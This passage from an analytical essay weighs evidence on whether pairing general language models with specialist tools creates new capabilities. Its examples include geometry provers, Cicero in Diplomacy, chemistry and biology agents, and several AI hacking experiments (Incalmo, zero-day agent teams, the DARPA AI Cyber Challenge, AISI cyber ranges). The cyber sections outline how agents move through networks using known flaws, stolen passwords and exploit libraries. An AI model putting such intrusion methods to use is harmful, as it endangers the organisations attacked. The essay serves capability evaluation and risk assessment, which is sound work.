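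Publicly available models at the time were much weaker on their own. *MathArena* (2025), which tests models on newly released contests, found that they scored below 40% on the 2025 problems. But *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) reports a gold-level result from general models inside a scaffold that made them check and revise their own proofs. Every part of this loose combination is the same kind of general model, so the gain is better described as a latent ability that the scaffold brought out.

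In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced perfect scores of 42. The olympiad's organisers graded both, according to Jurnalul's *Inteligența artificială a luat scor perfect la Olimpiada Internațională de Matematică* (2026), whereas perfect scores for four other companies' models came from a test that an investor ran and AI agents graded. Neither Huawei nor Xiaohongshu has published enough for outsiders to compare computing power or number of attempts, as Asharq Al-Awsat's *نموذجا ذكاء اصطناعي صينيان يحلّان مسائل أولمبياد الرياضيات بلا خطأ* (2026) reports. The lack of detail makes it hard to rule out a specialist component, particularly in Huawei's entry, which the company describes as a system.

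These scores are for whole contests, while the AlphaGeometry test used 30 selected geometry problems, so they aren't directly comparable, but the trend is clear enough. In early 2024 a leading general model could not prove any of the 30, and adding it to the engine barely improved the engine's results. By 2025 general models were solving most of an olympiad paper without an engine. The specialist in the five-stage example lost most of its value in the same way.

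The specialist may still be worth having for other reasons. A geometry engine that needs a few seconds on an ordinary processor probably uses far less computation than a large model reasoning for hours. It can also check a proof mechanically. Luong and Lockhart say that Google DeepMind is still working on its formal systems, and they expect agents that combine fluent language with verified reasoning to be valuable.

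### Cicero and the game of Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game in which seven players compete for territory. Each turn, they negotiate privately in pairs, make non-binding promises, and then all reveal their moves at once. To win, a player has to negotiate well enough to get help from the others and also choose good moves.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) introduced Cicero, an agent from Meta that joins a dialogue model to a strategic planner. The dialogue model was a fairly small language model, with 2.7 billion parameters, that the team trained further on messages from about 40,000 online games. By itself, it imitated how people write during a game, but it was poor at identifying legal or wise moves and sometimes contradicted itself or the state of the board.

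The planner had the opposite weakness. A program can learn chess or Go by playing against itself, because strong play works against any opponent. In a game that depends on allies, a program trained this way may learn habits that humans can't understand. Bakhtin and colleagues had already seen this in a version of Diplomacy without messages, where an algorithm that was superhuman in two-player versions did poorly in games with human players.

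Cicero's planner therefore predicts what the other players will do by assuming that each of them wants to win but also behaves roughly like a human. For each player it looks for the strategy that maximises

*u* − λ*D*

where *u* is the player's expected result, *D* measures how far the strategy departs from what a model of human play would predict, and λ sets how much that departure counts. With a large λ the planner expects ordinary human moves, and with a small one it expects ruthless moves. The human-play model takes the conversation into account, so a message from an opponent changes the prediction. If England says it will withdraw its fleet, Cicero expects a withdrawal and may pull back too, unless doing so would leave it too exposed.

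The planner then passes an "intent" (a set of moves for Cicero and for the player it is writing to) to the dialogue model, which writes a message that fits. Neither part could do this without modification. The team had to label every message in the training data with the moves it implied, retrain the dialogue model on the labels, and build filters to catch messages that were nonsensical or gave away too much. In the five-stage example, the hand-overs between the parts always worked. Cicero suggests that getting close to that can take a lot of engineering.

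Expert players rated messages written for 126 game situations. They judged 21% to be of notably high quality when the dialogue model was given only the conversation, 29% when it was also given the board, and 37% when it was given an intent from the planner as well. Across the same three conditions, the share of messages that fitted Cicero's plan rose from 76% to 83% to 93%. The planner therefore improved the messages, though most were still not rated as notably high quality.

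Cicero played 40 live games in an online league, where its opponents did not know it was a machine. Its average score was 25.8%, compared with 12.4% for its 82 human opponents. It ranked in the top 10% of participants who played more than one game, and second among the 19 who played at least five. Bakhtin and colleagues suspect that the time pressure of five-minute negotiation periods helped to hide its mistakes.

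The article reports no league games in which the planner or the dialogue model played without the other, so it doesn't show how much better the combination did than the stronger of the two alone. It seems very likely that both would have done worse. Cicero is good evidence that two systems that each lack a skill needed for a task can perform it well together. It is weaker evidence about the size of the gain, and no evidence about whether the gain would remain with a better general model.

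### From planning experiments to running them

The same idea becomes a safety concern when the combined system can make things. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, imagine three narrow systems: one that plans research, one that predicts the properties of molecules and one that synthesises chemicals. The planner can't check whether its plans would work, the predictor doesn't select which molecules to study, and the synthesis system only makes what is specified. Together, they could propose a compound, predict its effects, make it, test it and use the result to choose the next one. Hammond and colleagues argue that the combined system might design dangerous compounds far beyond what any of the three could manage alone.

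They compare this to a machine-learning method that pairs an "actor", which picks actions without looking ahead, with a "critic", which only scores them. Together they can learn to plan over long periods. The comparison makes the mechanism plausible, but it doesn't show that a chemical version exists. The Cooperative AI Foundation published the work, and its summary, *New Report*, says that most of the dynamics have not yet emerged, referring to the report's multi-agent risks in general.

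Parts of the laboratory workflow exist. *Autonomous chemical research with large language models* (2023) introduced Coscientist, which let GPT-4 search the web, read equipment manuals, run code and operate laboratory instruments. In *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools* (2024), Bran, Cox and colleagues connected GPT-4 to 18 expert-designed tools to create an agent called ChemCrow. Bran, Cox and colleagues write that "new capabilities emerge" from the combination, and ChemCrow planned and carried out the synthesis of an insect repellent and three catalysts.

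Connecting a language model to a laboratory does create a new capability in one sense, because the model can't synthesise anything on its own. But by that standard, almost any laboratory connected to a model counts as a new capability. To judge danger, it would be more useful to compare the combination with the same equipment directed by a chemist or by ordinary software. *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry* (Ramos, Collison and White, 2024) lists the lack of standard benchmarks among the field's main challenges, and this lack makes such comparisons difficult.

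People have also done much of the work in these systems. *ChatGPT Research Group for Optimizing the Crystallinity of MOFs and COFs*, a study of porous materials, divided a project among seven GPT-4 assistants with different specialities, and human researchers delegated tasks to them. *Accelerating Catalyst Materials Discovery With Large Artificial Intelligence Models*, a review from February 2026, describes most studies of language models in catalysis as proofs of concept that depend on narrow tasks, carefully chosen tools and substantial human oversight. If a chemist picks the tools and steps in when something goes wrong, a test of the combined system partly measures the chemist's skill.

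Newer systems need less supervision for research done on a computer. Kosmos, which *Speak to a Protein* (2026) describes, works for hours at a time, reading thousands of papers and running tens of thousands of lines of analysis code on a single task. *Speak to a Protein* still calls fully autonomous scientific systems a grand challenge. Kosmos automates much of the work of Hammond and colleagues' planner, but it can't make a compound through reading and analysis alone.

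### Advice without skilled hands

A person has to do any laboratory work that has not been automated. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a randomised trial to test whether a language model can make up for that person's inexperience. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. All of them could use the internet, and half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers switched off.

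The participants worked alone on tasks modelled on the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were keeping cells alive, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 with the internet only (6.6%). The difference is well within what chance would produce.

This fits a simple explanation, that the model supplies knowledge but people still lack the manual skill. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. People who used the models more also did no better at growing cells than those who used them less.

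Hong and colleagues had expected novices to find growing cells hard because it depends on skills usually learned from a mentor, but 55% of the internet group managed it. The models seemed to help most with this task, with a success rate of 69% and success about six days sooner, though the difference in success rates fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The models helped less with assembling DNA, partly because they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials, errors that novices would struggle to notice. A better model or a specialist program for analysing sequences could therefore prevent some of the failures without any improvement in manual skill.

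The trial also can't rule out a meaningful benefit. Its designers had expected about 19% of the internet group and 40% of the model group to finish the core sequence, but so few finished in either group that a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that the models multiplied the success rate on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further on average, and for 21 of the 22 steps tracked, a larger share of the model group than of the internet group reached the step. The models were from mid-2025, and Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst that frontier models could do.

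They give the same warning about language models with added tools, including tools that automate laboratory work. Such tools would do the laboratory work that novices did in the trial, so the 5.2% is little evidence of their effect. Automation would still leave obstacles that the trial did not test, because the participants were given a fully equipped laboratory and never had to obtain materials, set up the equipment or join the separate tasks into one continuous process. Measuring what automation adds would take at least two more groups, one with automated equipment and no language model and one with both.

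## Experiments that join general models to specialist hacking systems

Hacking experiments are easier to repeat than laboratory ones because a tester can reset a simulated network and run an AI system against it again with one part of the system removed. Since 2024, several groups have joined general models to specialist hacking software, and some have removed parts to see how much each contributed.

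### Incalmo

In the hospital example, the specialist finds the flaw and the general model does everything else. *Incalmo* (Singer, Lucas and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that divides the work almost the other way round. The model only makes plans, and specialist programs carry them out.

Singer and colleagues tested it on 40 simulated networks of 22 to 50 machines. Each network had data to steal or important machines to take over. One copies the network of Equifax, an American credit agency. In 2017, attackers got into two of Equifax's web servers through a publicly known flaw, found plain-text passwords on one, and used them to steal data from 48 databases. The researchers counted a system as successful on a network if it reached at least one target in any of five attempts.

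To see what a model could do without Incalmo, the researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025, a command line and a prompt they had written with a security expert. It succeeded on 3 of the 40 networks. Looking closely at two of the networks, they found that 47% to 90% of each model's actions were irrelevant, such as attacks on services that had no flaw. The models also got 6% to 41% of the relevant actions wrong. One mistake can end an attack on a network, because an attacker who fails to take over a machine can't see what lies behind it.

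With Incalmo, the model chooses among five tasks: scanning a network, moving to another machine, gaining higher permissions, searching a machine for information, and taking data out. Ordinary programs with no language model then carry out the task. To move to a server the model has selected, for example, a program looks up the server's known flaws, searches a library for a matching exploit and runs it. Incalmo also records every machine, flaw and password it finds, and works out possible attack routes. The model can query these records, so its input doesn't fill up with old command output. In one run without Incalmo, the input reached 54,000 tokens after 108 commands.

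With the same model and the same 75-minute limit per attempt, Incalmo succeeded on 37 of the 40 networks. It succeeded in all five attempts on 28 of them, and no attempt cost more than about $15. However, it reached every target on only 9 networks. Singer and colleagues then changed parts of the system and tested the new versions on smaller sets of networks.

| System | General model | Networks with a success |
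|---|---|---|
| Command line only | Sonnet 4 | 3 of 40 |
| Incalmo | Sonnet 4 | 37 of 40 |
| Incalmo | Ten models, one at a time | 6 to 9 of 10 |
| Incalmo without the five tasks | The same ten models | 0 of 10 |
| Incalmo with a model carrying out all five tasks | Sonnet 3.5 | 0 of 3 |

In the version without the five tasks, the model could still use 19 smaller actions, such as reading a file or running a particular exploit. These were much the same actions that the specialist programs use, but the model still failed. It seems to have lacked reliable routines for combining them. This version also removed free use of the command line, which may be why it did even worse than the version with only the command line, which succeeded on 2 of those 10 networks. Removing the model's access to the records and routes had a smaller effect, reducing the number of networks it succeeded on by one to five,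 depending on the model.

When Sonnet 3.5 took over all five tasks from the specialist programs, the system failed on all three networks. But it could still succeed when Sonnet 3.5 took over only one task. For example, it succeeded on all three networks when Sonnet 3.5 handled only the moves between machines. The difference is probably because small failure rates add up over a long attack, as in the five-stage example. The test was small, though, and Singer and colleagues allowed the model only ten exchanges per task.

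The biggest gap in the experiment is that nobody ran the specialist programs without a model. A simple loop could have them scan every machine they can reach, try every matching exploit, search every machine they take over, and repeat. This might work well, since Incalmo already suggests routes and the choice of model made fairly little difference. Small models with Incalmo succeeded on 9 of 10 networks, compared with 2 for larger models with a command line. Singer and colleagues did test Caldera, an attack tool from MITRE that uses no language model, and it made little progress, often attacking the machine it was running on. But Caldera has its own actions and ways of choosing between them, so we can't infer from its failure how Incalmo's programs would do under a simple loop.

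The jump from 3 networks to 37 is therefore a gain over the model alone, and the gain over the best single component could be much smaller. The systems also weren't compared on equal budgets of tokens or money. Incalmo would cross a danger threshold set at success on half of the networks, while the model with a command line would not. However, the networks had no defenders, and the same team built both the networks and the programs, so the exploit library may fit these networks better than it would fit a real company's. This also isn't a new kind of attack, because the model sometimes succeeded alone and people have long broken into networks through known flaws.

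### A planner with a team of specialists

Zhu, Kellermann and colleagues (2026), in *Teams of LLM Agents can Exploit Zero-Day Vulnerabilities*, tested their specialists without a planner. Their full system attacks websites. A planning agent explores the site and decides what to try, and a manager then chooses among six agents. Four each specialise in one class of flaw, such as those that let an attacker insert commands into a site's database. One runs ZAP, an existing program that scans websites for flaws, and one is a generalist. Each agent has its own instructions and tools, and most have a few documents about their speciality.

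The manager can use one agent's findings to direct another. In one run on a web content management system, the agent for database flaws failed three times, but its attempts drew attention to the administrator's page. The manager then sent a different specialist to the menus on that page, where it found a flaw.

Zhu and colleagues used 14 real flaws that became public in 2024, after the cut-off date of the training data for their model, GPT-4. They call these zero-days, meaning that the agents had no description of them, although the rest of the world did. GPT-4 is now a very old model, so the scores say little about what current systems can do. The comparison between versions of the system is still useful. (The figures below the top row are approximate, because Zhu and colleagues report them as ratios.)

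| System, using GPT-4 | Success within five attempts | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|
| Planner and specialists | 42% | 18% |
| The same, without the documents | 34% | 9% |
| Planner with one generic agent | 21% | 9% |
| Single agent | 21% | 4% |
| Specialists chosen at random, no planner | 7% | 1% |

Over five attempts, the full team succeeded on 42% of the flaws, twice the single agent's 21%. The planner with a generic agent did no better than the single agent, and the specialists without a planner did worse. This is consistent with the planner and the specialists each depending on the other. But the test had only 14 flaws, so the full team succeeded on just three more than the single agent, six compared with three.

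Two existing security tools, ZAP and Metasploit (a collection of ready-made exploits), scored 0%, as did MetaGPT, a team of agents designed for general work. A single agent succeeded on roughly 75% of the flaws when Zhu and colleagues told it what the flaw was and where to look. Without that information, the single agent therefore failed mostly because it couldn't find the flaw. The team made up a bit less than half of the difference between the single agent's scores with and without the information.

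Zhu and colleagues also did not compare the systems on equal budgets. An attempt by the team cost $4.39 on average, and an attempt by the agent that was told about the flaw cost $3.52. The paper reports no cost for the single agent that wasn't told. That agent succeeded in 4% of attempts, so it would need about 13 independent attempts to match the team's success rate over five. To compete, it would have to cost much less per attempt.

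It is also debatable whether this is composition. Every member of the team is GPT-4 with different instructions, documents and tools, so the gain could come from an ability GPT-4 already had, which a good scaffold brought out. The single agent came from earlier work in which testers described the flaws to it, and it was probably developed with less care than the team. Giving one agent all the documents and tools would have been a fairer test.

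Replacing GPT-4 with o3, a later OpenAI model with better reasoning, lowered the team's score to 36%, a difference of one flaw. In 30% of its attempts, o3 copied commands from the specialists' documents without adapting them to the target website. The same documents had helped GPT-4, so a specialist component that helps one model may hinder another.

### The AI Cyber Challenge

DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge is closer to the hospital example because its entrants joined fuzzers to general models. It succeeded the 2016 tournament but used real open-source software, according to *ATLANTIS* (2025), which describes the winning system. As in 2016, the teams couldn't intervene once the contest had started, according to *PatchIsland* (2026), an account of the winner's patching agents.

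The most thorough analysis is *SoK*, by Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), who had access to the organisers' records and all seven finalists' code. Several of the researchers belonged to the winning team, Team Atlanta. The final, in August 2025, lasted about 143 hours. The organisers had planted 63 flaws in the scored projects, which were versions of real C and Java programs. The systems had to produce an input that triggered each flaw, usually by crashing the program, and a patch that fixed it. The systems didn't have to break into anything, so the contest tested only one stage of an intrusion.

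The finalists combined language models with fuzzers in several ways. A fuzzer rarely produces valid inputs for a program that accepts only a strict format. In six of the seven systems, a language model therefore read the code and wrote small scripts that produced suitable inputs, which the fuzzer then altered. In five systems, the model also wrote inputs meant to trigger a flaw directly. Most of these first used the model and standard code-analysis tools to find suspicious places in the code. If an input nearly worked, the system passed it to the fuzzer, since a small change might make it succeed. Three systems also gave the model data on which parts of the program the fuzzer had reached.

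Zhang and colleagues ran standard fuzzing on the 63 planted flaws to estimate what the fuzzers could have done alone. It found 34 of them. It found 30 of the 40 flaws in C programs but only 4 of the 23 in Java programs, where inputs often have more complicated structures. Six of the finalists each found between 7 and 16 of the 29 flaws that fuzzing missed, and together they found 22.

Fifteen of the 22 flaws were in recent changes to a program. The systems could see what had changed, work out why the change was dangerous and write an input to trigger the flaw. Other flaws required a valid PDF file or spreadsheet, or could be reached only through a step that compressed or re-encoded the input. Triggering these flaws takes some understanding of what a program is for, which untrained helpers on Mechanical Turk had also contributed to Mechanical Phish.

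Zhang and colleagues credit the language models with most of this advantage, since most teams had added little else to ordinary fuzzing. Two teams also used fuzzers that steer towards a chosen part of the code, but those fuzzers found no flaws in recent changes that the other systems had missed. This argument is reasonable but indirect. They acknowledge that they didn't remove parts from the finalists' systems and run them again.

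Nobody ran the models without the fuzzers either, so the result is a gain over fuzzing, not necessarily over the best single component. Zhang and colleagues made the fuzzing test easier by running it only on the parts of each project that they knew contained a flaw. But each run lasted at most six hours on 16 processor cores, and they note that longer runs might have found more. Each finalist could spend up to $85,000 on computing and $50,000 on language models, or about $2,500 in total for each of the 53 projects in the final. No team spent its full allowance, though, and Zhang and colleagues mention budgets of hundreds of dollars per challenge.

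The finalists also found 25 previously unknown flaws that nobody had planted, and patched 12 of them. Every team found at least one. These are the most convincing finds, because the organisers had based most of the planted flaws on old ones. The 54 "new vulnerabilities" that Schneier, Adkins and Evron cited were probably planted flaws. The finalists can have found at most 56 planted flaws. Schneier, Adkins and Evron also gave a figure of four hours, which doesn't match the length of the final.

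For patching, Zhang and colleagues did test general agents alone. They gave Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, an input that triggered each of the 63 flaws and asked for a fix. It fixed 33 correctly. Another 20 of its patches passed every automatic check, but experts who read them found them wrong. A simpler agent fixed 31, and at least one of the two agents fixed 36. The finalists fixed 16 flaws that neither agent could, but missed 9 that at least one agent could fix. By these counts, the finalists patched 43 planted flaws in total. Their task was harder than the agents' because they usually had to find a flaw before fixing it.

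Many of the finalists' failures came from the connections between parts. One flaw crashed its program only on the second run, so systems that checked an input by running it once threw away correct answers. One project took up about a terabyte of disk space, which probably explains why two strong teams scored almost nothing afterwards. Another team lost most of its patching points because of a bug in how it submitted patches. Team Atlanta scored 392.8 points to the runner-up's 219.4, largely because its system kept working throughout. Zhang and colleagues estimate that a system that reliably applied only the basic techniques would have finished in the top three. Like the pair in the five-stage example, several finalists seem to have lost much of their advantage to failed hand-overs.

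### XBOW's leaderboard claim

XBOW, a company developing an autonomous security-testing system, claims that its agent, when paired with a recent general model, reached first place on the leaderboard of HackerOne, a platform where companies pay outsiders to report flaws. *Frontier Model Performance on Offensive-Security Tasks*, an assessment by the AI security company Irregular, attributes the claim to XBOW and offers no independent check.

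First place would be impressive, because expert researchers had historically dominated the ranking. It would also be evidence from real companies' software, which experiments with simulated networks can't provide. But the ranking compares XBOW with human researchers. To measure what XBOW's agent adds, someone would have to compare it with the same general model in a simple scaffold. They would also have to run the agent with an older model to measure what the newer one adds. The ranking also doesn't show how many attempts failed, what they cost, or how much work people did before submitting a report. Without that information, the claim is weak evidence for any kind of new capability.

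Irregular's own tests have a similar problem. On its hardest hacking tasks, leading models' success rate rose from almost zero in mid-2025 to about 60% by late autumn. Both the models and their scaffolds changed during that time, and Irregular attributes the improvement to a combination of better reasoning, training data and tools. The tests can't show how much each contributed.

### Where multi-stage agents get stuck

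Irregular also reports that models are good at individual steps, such as writing a correct command, but bad at overall strategy. If that is right, specialists that carry out individual steps would give the model an ability it already has. Yet Incalmo's specialists carry out individual steps, and the system failed without them. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (Lohrasbi, Mamun and colleagues, September 2026), a study for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, looked more closely at where agents fail.

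In Lohrasbi and colleagues' system, a model plans and writes commands, a program runs them, and a second instance of the model judges whether each step worked. They tested it on two simulated intrusions, in which the attacker already controls one machine and has to find passwords, move to other machines and reach protected files. A human expert divided the intrusion into steps for some runs, while in others the model did this itself, with varying amounts of information about its surroundings. The researchers picked the best run for each model and setting, and five other models read the logs and named the main cause of trouble. The four models they compared most fully, including Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.1, date from late 2025.

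On the easier intrusion, the main problem depended on how much help the model got. When the model planned its own steps from a stated objective, the judges blamed planning for all four models. In 25 of 30 judgments (which include two weaker models), they mentioned an assumption the agent had no evidence for. A typical agent assumed that a password for one account would work for another. When it didn't, the agent tried the same password with different tools and never questioned the assumption. When the expert supplied the steps, the most common complaint was faulty commands, in 18 of 30 judgments, so fixing the plan seems to have exposed a weakness in execution.

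The harder intrusion fits this pattern less well. Even with the expert's steps, no agent reached the last three of the ten, and the judges still blamed planning for the failures of two of the four models. In all 20 judgments of these runs, the judges found that the agent had not adapted meaningfully after a failure. When the models used their own steps, faulty execution was the main cause of failure for three of the four. So Irregular's division between good tactics and bad strategy looks too simple, at least for these models. An agent did adapt in one run on the easier intrusion, where Opus 4.5 gave up on extracting passwords from the machine, tried guessing them across accounts instead, and completed the objective.

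The judges also listed the checking model or the surrounding software as contributing to the failure in 72% to 100% of judgments, depending on the setting. The checker sometimes accepted a file's existence as proof that a program had run, and the planner then based its next steps on a run that hadn't happened.

These findings are less certain than those from experiments that removed a part and reran the test. The sample contains only the best runs, so it can't show how often each problem occurs. The judges also often disagreed. At least four of the five chose the same main cause in only 12 of the 23 runs by the four main models. Nobody replaced a weak part with a better one to see whether the agent got further.

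Still, the failures suggest which specialists would be worth trying. Programs like Incalmo's could take over the commands that models write badly. On the harder intrusion, for example, agents repeatedly failed to install a working remote-control program on the next machine, a job Incalmo's specialists do. A simple program could also do part of the checking model's job by testing whether a password opens an account or whether a newly installed program reports back. It is harder to think of a specialist that would make an agent question its own assumptions, and a better general model may be the more likely remedy.

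A specialist in finding unknown flaws would probably have added little to either intrusion, because both relied on badly configured machines and stolen passwords. Incalmo's networks also had known flaws and exposed passwords. A flaw finder would matter more on a network without such openings, but neither the intrusions nor the Incalmo experiments involved a network like that.

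## Whether general models now make the specialist unnecessary

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests new models, has built a simulated network without such openings. In December 2026 it announced that two general-purpose models had taken control of the network without a separate flaw finder. Results like this support the objection that if one general model can find flaws, exploit them and plan the rest of an intrusion, the danger comes from that model, and joining a specialist to it adds little.

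Even if a general model matches the specialist's skill at its own task, the specialist could still be faster, cheaper or less prone to mistakes. The objection that general models have caught up assumes that a part which supplies no missing skill adds nothing that matters. In the five-stage example, the gain did shrink to nothing as the general model caught up, and something similar happened to AlphaGeometry's engine, but the example measured only success rates.

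### AISI's simulated networks

The best evidence for the claim about skill comes from AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for testing attacks. One range, The Last Ones, involves a 32-step attack on a company network. AISI estimates the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published by AISI in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. Mythos Preview completed 22 steps on average, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

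A month later, AISI tested a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of the same model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. With so few attempts, the rise from 3 to 6 could be luck. But the newer checkpoint also finished AISI's other range, Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

| Range | Model | Attempts that finished the range |
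|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

AISI also has shorter tasks that test only the specialist's stage, such as finding and exploiting a weakness in a website. Six of them would take an expert eight hours or more, though most of these times are estimates. Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with a fairly tight token limit.

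The Last Ones and Cooling Tower were easy targets in some ways. AISI gave the models access to the network at the start, nobody was defending it, and setting off an alarm cost the attacker nothing. Zero Energy, the newest range, was meant to be harder. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that it has stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. It simulates a company doing sensitive research, and the attacker has to gain administrator control of the research section. The two Astra models, both from OpenAI, succeeded in every completed run, according to Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*. (An unrelated fault cut one run short.)

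Adding a specialist can't raise the success rate by more than the general model's own failure rate. On The Last Ones, the newer Mythos Preview has a 60% success rate, so a specialist could add at most 40 percentage points. On Zero Energy, AISI observed twelve successes in twelve runs. That result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 78%, so a specialist may still be able to improve it.

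The test conditions were still easier for an attacker than those in most companies. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists AISI's caveats. Each machine ran automated protection, but no person or AI system responded to alarms. AISI had turned off one of Windows' main password protections because it didn't work well in the simulation. A mistake in the router's settings also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the machines on the outside. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* reports that Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy technology chief, wrote that the results don't prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

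The models also had specialist software available. They started on a machine running Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with many hacking tools, and AISI didn't repeat the test without those tools. So Zero Energy is evidence that the models didn't need an AI system specialised in finding flaws, which is the kind of specialist the objection is about, but not that they didn't need specialist software.

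AISI also observed the Astra models building or repairing their own tools when the existing ones were not enough, which no model had done in its earlier ranges. This makes it harder to separate the general model from the specialist, because a general model that writes a small program for attacking one kind of service has, in a sense, made its own specialist. The result is still a combination of the two, even though nobody supplied the specialist separately.

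### A general scaffold with a library of exploits

A large experiment from June 2026 also seems at first to favour the objection. In *The Emergence of Autonomous Penetration Capabilities in Large Language Model-Powered AI Systems*, Luo, Dai and colleagues (2026) tested how well general models could break into servers without help designed for the task. They gave 19 models the same simple scaffold, the address of a server and the goal of taking control of it, but no hints about what the server was running.

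The experiment used 30 publicly known flaws that each let an attacker run commands on the server. Luo and colleagues built ten servers for each flaw, 300 in total. Half of the servers ran the flawed program alongside one secure program and half alongside three, so a model first had to work out which program to attack. A model had three attempts at each server, with limits such as 40 minutes or 40 steps per attempt, and needed to succeed only once.

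The weakest model, from September 2024, broke into about 11% of the servers with three secure programs. The strongest, Gemini 3 Pro Preview from November 2025, broke into 69.3% of the servers with one secure program and 68.7% of those with three. The extra programs made little difference to most models. Success also correlated closely with scores on LiveBench, a test of general ability, at 0.89 for servers with one secure program and 0.83 for those with three. This suggests that the danger comes from the general model.

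However, the scaffold that Luo and colleagues call general-purpose included Metasploit, the collection of ready-made exploits that scored 0% by itself in the test by Zhu and colleagues. One of the 30 flaws became public in April 2025, three months after Gemini's training data ended, and Luo and colleagues count it as unknown to the model. Gemini exploited it by recognising the program on the server and finding a matching exploit that someone had already written for Metasploit.

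The failures also suggest that the library mattered a lot. Luo and colleagues attribute 46% of failures to inadequate tools. For instance, Metasploit had no exploit for one of the flaws, so no model that relied on it could succeed. They attribute another 42% to models using the tools badly. A model might search for an exploit by a program's exact version number when the library listed only the program's name, or keep adjusting the wrong exploit. Luo and colleagues conclude that tools and their use, not reasoning, now limit leading models. But persisting with the wrong exploit looks like a failure of reasoning too, and it resembles the failure to adapt that Lohrasbi and colleagues' judges noticed.

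So the experiment tested a general model together with an exploit library, and tested neither alone. A simple program that tried every matching exploit in Metasploit might have done quite well against these servers, as it might have against Incalmo's networks. A model of the Mythos generation might also do better than those in the experiment by writing its own exploits where the library has none. That would remove some of the failures that Luo and colleagues attribute to tools, and would be evidence that a general model had replaced the library.

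### How much better Mythos Preview is at finding flaws

Anthropic's claims about Mythos Preview are hard for outsiders to check. Anthropic has withheld the details of most of the flaws the model found, because over 99% of them had no fix when it announced the model. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile blog post by flyingpenguin, criticizes the seven pages about hacking in Anthropic's report on the model for not containing the word "fuzzer" or any baseline for comparison. Its tone is unfair to Anthropic in places, but the criticism matters here because, without a fuzzer to compare the model with, we can't tell how much of the specialist's work it does better and how much it simply duplicates.

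The research organisation Epoch AI combined public results from about fifteen hacking tests in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). Most of the tests measure how well a model can turn a flaw into a working exploit. On the combined scale, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months, and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. The tests include AISI's ranges, so this isn't entirely separate evidence, but it does suggest that the gain in writing exploits was real.

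The gain in finding flaws is less certain. Epoch AI found that 21 well-known organisations recorded 142% more serious vulnerabilities in April 2026 than the 2025 baseline, and 262% more in May. The rise coincided with the release of Mythos Preview, but also with a programme in which Anthropic offered companies up to $100 million in free use of its models to look for flaws. Earlier models might have found many of the same flaws if someone had spent as much on running them.

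Results from curl, a widely used data-transfer library, suggest that other tools had already been doing well. After several AI scanners had checked curl's code, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than the earlier tools. But Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, considered Mythos Preview as good as elite human researchers. Epoch AI concludes that general models were probably already good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview's advantage is more that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

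This analysis contains no direct comparison with fuzzing. The closest is Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test, in which a model has to find a flaw in a program and exploit it as far as it can, with a crash counting as the lowest level of success. Mythos Preview caused a crash in 76.7% of cases, its successor Mythos 5 in 80%, and Claude Opus 4.8 in 61.5%. These results compare the models with each other, but not with a fuzzer given the same computing budget. By reading the code, a model might find everything a fuzzer would, or it might miss some flaws that turn up only after many repeated attempts.

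Even the newest models in Epoch AI's collection often failed at complete operations. In Irregular's set of scenarios, which a system must carry out from start to finish, Mythos Preview succeeded in 29.2% of runs, Mythos 5 in 36.7% and Opus 4.8 in 16.6%. These rates leave plenty of room for a specialist agent to help.

### AISLE's test with small models

AISLE, a company that runs an AI system for finding and fixing software flaws, argues that the model matters less than the system around it. *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, written by its chief scientist, Fort, in April 2026, reported that small, cheap models could reproduce much of the analysis of the flaws Anthropic had used to show off Mythos Preview. All eight models he tried recognised a 17-year-old flaw in FreeBSD, a free operating system. The smallest used 3.6 billion of its parameters at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens.

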